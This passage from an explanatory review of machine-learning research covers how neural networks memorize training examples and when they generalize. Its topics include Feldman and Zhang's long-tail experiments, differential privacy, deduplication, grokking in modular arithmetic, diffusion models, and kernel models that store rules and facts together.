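Feldman and Zhang then removed the memorized images and retrained. Without the 32% of ImageNet images that scored at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points, probably because most random images are easy and the network can learn the same thing from others.

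The memorized images helped accuracy more than random ones did, but most of them can't have helped much. Removing all of them, about 410,000 images, made the network get 1,700 fewer of ImageNet's 50,000 test images right (3.4%), or one fewer for every 240 images removed. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, because a learner that can't distinguish useful rare examples from useless ones has to memorize both.

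*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found the same pattern in three text classification datasets, using an approximation of the memorization score that takes less compute. On all three, removing the most memorized training examples lowered test accuracy clearly more than removing an equal number of random ones.

### Pairs of similar images

More specifically, the theorem predicts that a memorized example should help with new examples of the same rare kind and with little else. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. An influence of 0.15 means that training on the first image raises the probability of classifying the second correctly by 15 percentage points.

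| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended strongly on a single training image, as the theorem predicts for kinds of image that appear once in the training set. MNIST had few such pairs of training and test images, which is also consistent with the theorem, since handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

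To see what these training images contribute, Feldman and Zhang removed all of them from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 images or 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 test images in the pairs accounted for 2.38 of those points, as accuracy on them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Memorizing these training images thus helped the network classify a few similar test images and made almost no difference to the rest.

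Part of this benefit is an artifact of how CIFAR-100 was assembled, because the dataset contains many near-duplicates. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from one set of photos taken together. A network gains less from memorizing such images if the photos it is later used on have no near-copies in its training set. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the images looked alike but did not come from the same set.

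The pairs are fairly reproducible. Two separate batches of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each batch also appeared in the other. Networks with other designs memorized much the same images, especially if their accuracy was similar.

### What critics dispute

The later paper *Is Memorization Actually Necessary for Generalization?* challenges Feldman and Zhang's method, including the removal test. Removing all the memorized images changes the mix of training data, so the network is then tested on kinds of image that its training set no longer covers. Suppose a class includes five photos of an unusual breed of dog, each with a score of 0.4. Removing all five will lower accuracy on that breed, but this only shows that a network needs some examples of the breed, not that it had to memorize any one of them.

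This objection is weaker against the evidence from pairs. A random 70% subset that leaves out one photo of the breed still contains, on average, 70% of the others, so a high influence means the others were not an adequate substitute for the missing photo.

Among networks that fit all their training labels, the more accurate ones memorize less almost by definition, because Feldman's score averages out to the generalization gap. This doesn't rule out that memorization helps them. A more accurate network may store fewer labels because it has learned better rules, and it could still lose accuracy if something stopped it from storing the labels it does store.

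Becker and colleagues question whether the score measures memorization. They point out that if two similar images differ from everything else in the dataset, neither will have a high score even if the network has memorized both, because each makes up for the loss of the other. On CIFAR-100, they found no correlation between Feldman and Zhang's scores and their own random-label test. But that test measures only whether a network's features distinguish an image from others, not whether the network needed the image to get its label right.

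In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang found that scores depended heavily on which layers they retrained. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and then trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorization had taken place in the frozen layers, which had already learned from every image and placed the unusual ones close to others of their class. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training therefore made little difference.

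These disputes about measurement don't affect the theorem, but they do weaken the removal test as evidence that networks must memorize, because removing an example removes everything the network could learn from it. A more direct test would train a network on every example while limiting how much it can learn from any one of them.

### Training that limits memorization

Differential privacy provides such a limit. A training procedure A is differentially private if removing any one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and every set O of possible trained models,

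Pr[A(S) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) is in O] + δ

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. When both are small, even someone who knows all the other examples can't reliably tell whether a particular one was in the training set.

The definition directly limits label memorization. Let O be the set of models that give example i its recorded label. If a fraction q of models trained without the example give that label, then at most e^ε × q + δ of those trained with it can. For example, 2% of networks that hadn't trained on the tabby mislabeled "dog" called it a dog. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so at most about 15% can call it a dog after training on it, compared with 95% after ordinary training. The same limit applies if the label is correct but surprising.

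Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step. They compute the weight change from each example, shrink any change above a fixed size, and add random noise to the total.

Differential privacy still makes language models perform much worse. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents and found no exact or near-exact continuations. But VaultGemma scored well below a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and Google compared its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

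The added noise also makes it harder to learn patterns that thousands of examples share, so only part of the five years of lost progress comes from being unable to memorize. The guarantee applies to each sequence individually, so a model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences.

Stronger evidence comes from Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, who reported in 2019 that private training lowers accuracy more for groups with few examples. If it only slowed learning in general, it might affect all groups about equally. In one of their experiments, a privately trained gender classifier lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which were rare in the training data, than on lighter-skinned ones. Feldman and Zhang attribute such results to the long tail, since accuracy on small groups depends more on memorization. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the cap on weight changes also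 slows ordinary learning most for examples that the network gets wrong, and these often come from small groups.

*Datamodels* (2022) notes a similar effect when engineers shrink networks by deleting some weights. Li and colleagues argue that current privacy methods discard unusual but valid examples along with the errors they are meant to suppress. This is hard to avoid when nothing in the data distinguishes valid examples from errors.

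### Repeated text

Language models also memorize text that brings them no measurable benefit. Katherine Lee and co-authors showed this in 2021 by removing duplicates from C4, a widely used collection of web text in which one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times. Language models with 1.5 billion weights trained on the cleaned data produced memorized text about a tenth as often as one trained on the original, and they reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps.

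This result doesn't conflict with the long-tail theorem, because a sentence that occurs 60,000 times isn't a rare example in Feldman's sense. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each text, so the model loses almost no information, only the repetition that made the exact wording worth storing.

Lee's team also found that more than 4% of the validation examples in standard text datasets overlapped with the training data. Models can get such examples right by reciting training text, so tests that include them make memorization look more useful than it is. The near-duplicates in CIFAR-100 cause the same problem.

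### Facts learned by rote

Exact wording matters less if a model can use what it has stored in other contexts. Language models often can repeat a sentence from training but can't answer a rephrased question about it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can still learn to use a fact after memorizing it in a meaningless form.

They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who wrote a book or who somebody's mother is. Training had two phases:

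1. **Rote learning.** The model repeatedly trained on strings made up of a name, a made-up token and another name, for example "Gene Finley", the token and "Cody Ross". Each relation had its own token, and nothing indicated what it meant.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The model trained briefly on ordinary questions about some of the same facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", with the answer "Cody Ross".

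Wu and colleagues then asked about the facts in new phrasings. In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights answered 36% of the questions correctly after 20 rounds of rote learning alone. Fine-tuning for one pass over half the facts, with one phrasing per relation, raised this to 76%. Using all the facts and ten phrasings raised it to 95%.

The model had also learned to retrieve facts that were absent from the second phase. For those facts, the average probability of the right answer to the fine-tuning question rose from 0.18 to 0.79. After fine-tuning on English questions, the model could answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It seldom gave the memorized names in response to unrelated questions. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion weights, improved in the same way.

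More rote learning led to better results. The table shows a test with 100 facts about authors. The second phase was always one pass over 50 facts with one phrasing.

| Rounds of rote learning | Correct after rote learning, when prompted with the token | Correct on new phrasings after fine-tuning | Average probability of the right answer on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
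| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

Rote learning kept helping after the model could recite every fact. After 10 or 20 rounds, fine-tuning on one question about one fact, repeated eight times, gave about 75% accuracy on new phrasings.

The model probably generalized because it already knew from its original training what "mother" means and how to rephrase and translate a question about one, so it only had to learn that the made-up token stood for that relation. Measurements inside the model support this. After fine-tuning, the similarity between its internal representations of the token and of new phrasings of the question rose from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The token's similarity to unrelated questions stayed at 0.50. The model did not generalize when Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of names without the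 token.

So the way of retrieving the facts generalized, but the model still had to store every pair of names, because it couldn't have worked out who Gene Finley's mother is from the other facts.

Rote learning helped much less with reasoning about the facts. After the model memorized who each person's mother was and trained on the reverse question for some of the pairs, it named the child in only 26% of the remaining cases, up from zero. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy was 14% without rote learning and after 5, 10 or 15 rounds of it, then 36% after 20. Because accuracy rose only at 20 rounds, this is weak evidence of a general benefit. When the prompt stated the facts, the same model correctly answered 100% of the reversed questions and 95% of the combined ones.

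### Useful and useless memorization

Memorizing a detail improves a model's predictions if the model couldn't have worked it out from the rest of its data and the detail will matter again. Both conditions hold for the label of an unusual bird that resembles a later test image, and for an invented mother's name that somebody later asks about. A wrong label meets only the first condition, since the rest of the data doesn't predict it and memorizing it rarely helps with new images. The exact wording of a duplicated web page usually meets neither condition, although a model needs exact wording to quote a poem or a law.

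Memorization has a modest measured benefit for images. The high-influence images on CIFAR-100 added about 2.5 points of accuracy, some of it due to near-duplicates. In Feldman's main numerical example, not memorizing singletons lowered accuracy by about 7 points. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Feldman and Zhang counted only strong influences and real networks can predict many rare labels from other examples.

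Memorization can also do harm by hiding the failures of a bad rule. Suppose nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, and a network learns to recognize the grass. It can then memorize the few cows photographed on beaches and bring its training loss close to zero. With so little loss left, further training won't teach it what a cow looks like, and it will fail on new photos of cows on beaches.

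## When does training replace memorization with a general rule?

On some tasks, a network learns a general rule long after it has memorized the training set, and its test accuracy jumps. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this delayed jump and gave it its name.

### A long delay

The team trained small transformers on a random part of each small arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. The team wrote each number as an arbitrary symbol, which didn't show its order or size.

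In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to approach 100%.

The delay between fitting the training examples and generalizing depends heavily on the amount of data. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On a task about rearranging five objects, networks trained on 25% to 30% of the possible examples took 40% to 50% longer to generalize for each percentage point of data removed. The time to fit the training examples hardly changed.

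Some networks did not generalize within the training budget, even though a short rule generated their data. This happened with the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when the networks had seen 95% of the table.

### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding the angles adds the numbers and sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically. It uses five speeds of rotation, or frequencies, w = 2πk/113, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

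1. For the inputs a and b, the network looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at each frequency.
2. It combines them with the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for the five frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

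For example, 100 + 30 is 17 modulo 113. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines are 1 and their total is 5 if the frequencies have equal weight. For c = 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. Adding the cosines from several frequencies clearly separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

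Nanda and colleagues tested this description by deleting parts of the computation. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the network's outputs cut its loss by 70%, and removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Deleting the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines made the network perform worse than uniform guessing. So by the end of training, the network had no working list of stored sums to use instead.

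*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks can reuse this method for multiplication by converting each number into an exponent and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which other training settings led to different circuits for modular addition.

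### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could follow the circuit through training. They measured how well the network performed with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on training examples without them.

- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400):** The network fits its training examples without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400):** Its answers to training examples come to depend on the frequencies, and its weights shrink. Training and test loss barely change.
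- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000):** The weights shrink faster, the memorized components disappear and test accuracy jumps.

The rule was therefore present well before test accuracy rose. A memorizing component can give confident wrong answers to new sums, and these can outweigh the output of a rule that is still weak. Test accuracy jumps suddenly when the rule's output starts to outweigh the wrong answers.

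### Why weight decay can favor the rule

The shrinking weights suggest a reason for the switch, which Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned into a testable theory. With weight decay, training minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (norm of the weights)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident. This takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it reaches a given confidence with a small norm. If the rule is more efficient than the memorized list, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the list.

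Whether memorization or a general rule is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. A memorizing circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, while a correct rule already covers them all. If, at some level of confidence, the rule needs a squared norm of 1,000 and memorization needs 1 for each example, the rule is more efficient once the dataset has more than 1,000 examples.

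| Training examples | Squared norm to memorize | Squared norm for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The weight decay penalty is smaller for the list below 1,000 examples and smaller for the rule above that. Doubling α doubles every penalty, so it doesn't change this critical dataset size. In real networks the penalty for memorizing doesn't have to rise in a straight line, but the argument holds as long as it rises while the penalty for the rule stays fixed.

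Grokking, the delayed switch from memorization to a general rule, requires the rule to be both more efficient than memorization and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. The simulation grokked when the general table had a norm of 1, the memorized table had a norm of 2, and the general table gained strength more slowly. When they raised the general table's norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When both tables gained strength equally fast, there was no delay.

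### Taking a rule away again

The theory predicts that a network that has learned the rule should stop using it if the dataset becomes too small. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113 until they answered everything correctly, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. This size was about the same whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The team called the collapse in test accuracy ungrokking and found it on other arithmetic tasks too.

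This is strong evidence that memorization doesn't always mean training failed to find the rule. These networks started with the rule, and training replaced it with a memorized list that had a smaller norm. A smaller norm doesn't necessarily mean a shorter description.

Near the critical training-set size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture of the two. To look for this, the team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 clearly ended with partial generalization, which the team calls semi-grokking, and one of these reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The rate of semi-grokking is low, but the theory allows such mixtures without requiring them, and they are hard to produce because efficiency varies with the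 random starting weights.

The two experiments also gave different results, which is more troubling. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with some 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the rule ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

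### A race between two processes

The efficiency theory assumes that networks memorize first. Song and Ye studied when this happens by timing memorization and generalization separately. They measured generalization time as the number of epochs a transformer needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions, and memorization time as the number it needed to fit random labels containing as much information as the training set. A network should grok if it memorizes faster than it generalizes, and otherwise generalize without a delay.

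Larger models memorize and generalize faster, but as model size increases, the time to memorize at first falls more steeply than the time to generalize. The table shows the results of the fitted formulas for models of two sizes.

| Division modulo | Parameters | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 200,000 | about 210 | about 120 |
| 113 | 1,000,000 | about 7 | about 21 |
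| 199 | 1,000,000 | about 58 | about 16 |

For modulus 113, the smaller model should generalize immediately and the larger one should grok. Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times cross was almost perfectly correlated with the size at which grokking started occurring in all ten runs. Grokking typically first appeared at a size about a third below the predicted one.

For a large enough table, the formulas predict that no model size will grok consistently. As models grow, the time to memorize levels off at around three epochs, while the time to generalize keeps falling, so memorization finishes first only within a range of model sizes. Larger primes mean more examples, which take longer to memorize, and this range shrinks to nothing at a prime of about 168. Song and Ye fitted the formulas to primes up to 139 and tested this prediction on larger ones. They found five cases of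 consistent grokking across 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199 for any size they tried, so the formulas predicted the trend correctly but put the boundary too low. The formulas also need refitting whenever the training settings change, and the measured time to generalize may include some memorization.

The race theory explains why a network first learns the solution it can learn fastest, while the efficiency theory helps explain which solution it keeps.

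### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues didn't use it in the run where generalization was delayed by nearly a million steps, but Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other regularization. Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their theory is that it doesn't explain grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also has a bias toward efficient circuits, weaker than that of weight decay, which would explain why grokking is slower and harder to produce without weight decay. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

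Other accounts put more emphasis on the initial weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace the delay to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. Networks with very large weights can fit the training data but generalize badly, and their weight norm must shrink before test loss falls. The team used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory and see large initial weights as one possible reason the rule develops late.

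Song and Ye also describe work that attributes the delay before generalization to slow feature learning. A network may first fit the data using its nearly unchanged random features and only later develop features that suit the task. In one example they cite, a network given a circular code for numbers from the start generalized immediately. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) similarly builds constraints into the network that leave it less freedom to memorize.

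Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples. They suggest that it can occur in any search that trades off error against complexity. Competing circuits are a good description of grokking in modular addition, where researchers have identified the general circuit. But because grokking also occurs without neural networks, a delayed jump in test performance elsewhere isn't evidence of such circuits.

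### When the rule comes first

Many networks learn a general rule first and memorize later. The model in the experiment by Du and colleagues, for example, gave correct sums before it memorized the errors in its data. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also learn in this order. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small photos of faces. They counted a generated face as memorized if it was at least three times closer to one training photo than to any other.

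With the standard model, image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of photos. Memorization began after about 300 steps per photo, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 photos and 3 million for 10,000. The period in which the model produces good, original faces therefore grows with the dataset. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) notes that a second group independently found the same linear relationship.

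Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay in memorization to the shape of the function the model has to learn. The function that fits the training photos perfectly is very jagged, and networks learn smooth functions first. The smooth approximation is close to the function that describes faces in general. The delay persisted when every step used the whole training set, so it doesn't occur just because a model with more photos sees each one less often in a given number of steps.

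If the dataset is large enough for the size of the model, memorization never sets in. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that larger diffusion models need larger datasets to move from memorization to generalization.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found a similar order in small language models. They invented a language in which every sentence has one word from each of five categories, in a fixed order, plus a filler word at the beginning or end. Each category had ten words, and training covered half of the 100,000 possible five-word combinations. Someone who knew the grammar perfectly but not which combinations were in the training set would need 20.9 bits to encode a sentence.

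Early in training, the code lengths for familiar and new sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. In the smallest model, both stayed close to that level. In the largest, the code length for familiar sentences later dropped below it, while that for new ones rose far above it. Training covered half of the combinations, so knowing exactly which ones can save only one bit per sentence on average. The largest model lost much of its ability to predict new sentences in exchange for at most that gain. It was trained without weight decay for the equivalent of 128 passes through the data, so it shows what a model does when nothing discourages memorization.

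### When the variety of the data decides

In other experiments, the order depends on how varied the training data are. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of probabilities for moving between ten states. A network can memorize the tables, recognize which chain produced a sequence and look up the probabilities. It can also predict the next state from what followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that works for any chain.

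| Chains in the training data | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorized the chains and never learned the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned the general method, then switched to memorization |
| More than about 7,000 | It should keep the general method indefinitely |

Even networks that ended up memorizing began with a crude general strategy, predicting each state from its overall frequency in the sequence.

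The lower threshold depends on which circuit predicts better early in training, because that circuit gets more of the later weight changes, which holds the other one back. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity for storing tables. This threshold is less certain because the team estimated it from how the time to switch grew with the number of chains, and a network that hasn't switched yet might still do so.

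These late switches to memorization may have a common cause. In modular addition, the rule predicts every answer with certainty, so a memorized list can't achieve a lower prediction loss, and pressures such as weight decay can determine which one the network uses. Faces, invented sentences and Markov chains contain chance details that no general rule predicts, so memorizing those details keeps lowering the training loss after the network has learned the rule.

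*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) fits this explanation. It trained a diffusion model to take pictures of two numbers and draw their sum. When each number had only one picture, the rule determined the correct output exactly, and the model grokked. It used sines and cosines much as Nanda's transformer did. Diffusion models therefore don't always learn in the same order.

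### Can pure memorization look like a rule?

Claims about whether memorization or a general rule comes first depend on telling the two apart from a network's behavior. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show how this can go wrong by reexamining a study by Jian and Manning, who tracked GPT-2's predictions for the words that follow different verbs. Differences between classes of verbs, such as "give" and "sell" versus "go" and "walk", appeared about 50 training steps before differences within a class. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns abstract classes before individual verbs.

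Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same tests to simulated learners that can't form classes at all. Each learner keeps a separate tally for every verb and estimates the probability of a following word as

(times the word followed this verb + k) / (observations of this verb + k × vocabulary size)

The larger the constant k, the less a single observation changes the learner's estimates. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, observing a word once raises its estimated probability from 0.1% to about 50% if k is 0.001, but to 0.2% if k is 1. When k was 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. When k was 1, class differences appeared first in 70% of runs and individual differences in 17%.

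Much of this comes from how the tests work. The test for classes checks only whether verbs are closer to their own class than to the other one, so it can detect a tiny difference. The test for individual verbs requires their differences to exceed a fixed size, which a cautious learner takes longer to reach. Houghton and Kapatsinski claim only that the order of these events can't rule out that GPT-2 is a pure memorizer, not that it is one.

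The early success on Wang and colleagues' invented language is also weaker evidence of abstract knowledge than it appears, though the later loss of generalization is still real. No test sentence had appeared in training, but each pair of neighboring category words had occurred in about 500 of the training combinations. A learner that counted which word follows which could therefore predict the new sentences without forming any categories. Modular addition gives firmer evidence, because a learner can't work out an unseen sum from counts for individual numbers, and researchers can examine the circuit that computes it.

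## How do general rules and memorized exceptions share one network?

After grokking, a network has a general rule but no memorized answers. Many other networks keep both, like the small model that learned to add and then memorized the wrong answers in its training data. For simple models, mathematicians have worked out how a single function can follow a rule and still fit the exceptions. Other researchers have found that, in trained networks, the rule and the exceptions often use the same parts, although the exceptions can be much easier to remove.

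### A smooth part and a spiky part

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, review several methods that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. In each case the fitted function is a sum of two parts:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Δ(x)

The first part, f₀, is simple and makes the predictions. The second, Δ, stays close to zero almost everywhere but has a spike at each training example, where it makes up the difference between f₀ and the recorded label. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that deep networks split in the same way, but the proofs cover only simpler methods.

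Spikes do little harm if they are narrow enough. Suppose a training set has 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, ten of them mislabeled. If a classifier copies the label of the nearest example, each example determines the output for about 1% of the range, so the wrong labels cause errors on about 10% of new predictions. A classifier that follows the correct rule except in a spike within 0.00005 of each mislabeled example gets only 0.1% wrong. More data doesn't help the first classifier. With 10,000 examples, each wrong label affects a hundredth as much of the range, but there are a hundred times as many wrong labels, so errors become rarer only if the spikes shrink faster than the gaps between examples.

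Common methods don't produce such narrow spikes when the inputs have few dimensions. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved this for kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with each training example using a similarity formula called the kernel. They considered functions that fit noisy data clearly better than the true function does and are about as smooth as the smoothest function that fits the data exactly. With common kernels and a fixed number of input dimensions, the error of any such function exceeds the optimum by at least a fixed multiple of the noise variance, however large the dataset. A similar result holds for very wide networks of standard (ReLU) units, under conditions that make them behave like kernel methods.

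Haas and colleagues then repaired the problem by adding a narrow spike to the kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ · k_spike(x, x′)

The spike term is 1 when the two inputs are identical and almost zero when they differ even slightly.

1. To fit the labels y exactly, the method solves (K + ρI)a = y, where a holds one weight per training example and K holds the smooth similarities between them. The spike contributes only the identity matrix I, because it links each example to itself alone.
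2. Ridge regression solves the same equation. This standard method uses a penalty of strength ρ to avoid fitting noise, so the smooth part of the new function is as good as a properly regularized prediction.
3. At training example i, the spike adds ρaᵢ, which is exactly what the smooth part left unexplained. At new inputs it adds almost nothing.

The team built the same split into a two-layer network by adding a tiny, rapid sine wave to the output of each ReLU unit. They trained it on 15 noisy points on a circle. Both this network and an ordinary ReLU network fitted the points, but the ordinary one predicted badly while the altered one predicted almost as well as possible. When the team deleted the sine waves from the trained network, a smooth curve close to the true function remained. The rule and the stored noise sit in separate terms here only because the team designed the network that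 way.

When inputs have very many dimensions, a model can more easily fit individual training examples without harming its other predictions. For example, a linear model's inputs might include 100,000 minor features, each randomly +1 or −1. The model can correct its answer on one training example by adding a small multiple of that example's minor features to its weights. The correction has its full effect on that example but only about 1/300 of the effect on a new input, because the new input's minor features match the example's only about half the time and their effects mostly cancel. A hundred such corrections also partly cancel each other, and together they change a new prediction by about 3% of the size of one correction. With only 100 minor features, they would change it by about as much as a whole correction. The exact result for linear regression, which Bartlett and colleagues review,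 is consistent with this example. Overfitting is harmless if the useful variation lies in a few strong directions and the rest is weak and spread across a great many others.

These results complicate the idea that networks predict well because training picks the smoothest function that fits the data. In the low-dimensional setting of Haas and colleagues, the smoothest such function predicts badly and a spikier one predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization, so a preference for smooth or small-norm functions helps only if it suits the data. The split into f₀ and Δ explains how a network can fit noise without ruining a good rule, but it doesn't explain why f₀ is a good rule.

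In Feldman's long-tail argument, memorizing a label lowers the error only if it also changes the model's answers on similar new examples, so a spike that affects only its own training example is harmless but doesn't help. Ideally, an exception for an unusual bird would cover other birds of its kind, while an exception for a mislabeled tabby would cover only that photo.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

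Most of this theory treats the fitted noise as a side effect. Farné and colleagues made it part of the task. In their Rules-and-Facts model, each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a rule, the sign of w·x for a hidden list of weights w. With probability ε it is a coin flip, which stands for an arbitrary fact. The learner sees n labeled examples without knowing which are facts, and Farné and colleagues measure two errors:

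- **Memorization error:** the share of the facts in the training set that the trained model gets wrong.
- **Generalization error:** the share of new inputs on which the model disagrees with the rule.

A model that had learned the rule perfectly but memorized no examples would score 0% on generalization and 50% on memorization, because half the coin flips agree with the rule by chance.

A linear classifier, with one weight per input number, can't do well on both. Weaker regularization helps it recall facts, but below a certain strength this makes it worse at the rule. Kernel methods have room for both. When d is large, Farné and colleagues show, only two numbers about the kernel matter, and it behaves like

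K(r) = μ₁² r + μ⋆² r²

where r is the similarity of two inputs. It is about 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. With d = 1,000, unrelated inputs typically have an r of about 0.03 in size, so r² is only about 0.001. The second term therefore links each example almost exclusively to itself, like the spike in the kernel of Haas and colleagues, and lets the model store facts. The first term carries the rule.

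For training with squared error, the team derived the amount of regularization that gives the best generalization:

λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆², or zero if this is negative

The formula shows that the storage term acts partly as regularization. Both keep the rule-learning term from fitting random labels, but the storage term also stores those labels. When 10% of the labels are facts, the bracketed expression equals 0.94, which gives three cases.

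| μ⋆² / μ₁² | Regularization that is best for the rule | Facts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.94 | Some | Forgets some | As good as this method allows |
| 0.94 | None | Recalls all | As good as this method allows |
| Above 0.94 | None | Recalls all | Worse |

The middle case shows that a kernel can recall every fact with little loss of generalization. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, such a kernel has a generalization error of 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method, which needn't recall any facts. If half the labels are facts, the ideal ratio rises from 0.94 to about 5.3, so a dataset with more exceptions needs a larger share of storage. With hinge loss, another common training objective, no kernel does best at both recall and generalization, though the conflict can be small.

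Spare capacity lets one network both learn general rules and memorize exceptions. In tests of models with a limited number of random features, which approach kernel methods as that number grows, perfect recall required enough features, and adding more allowed lower errors on both tasks at once.

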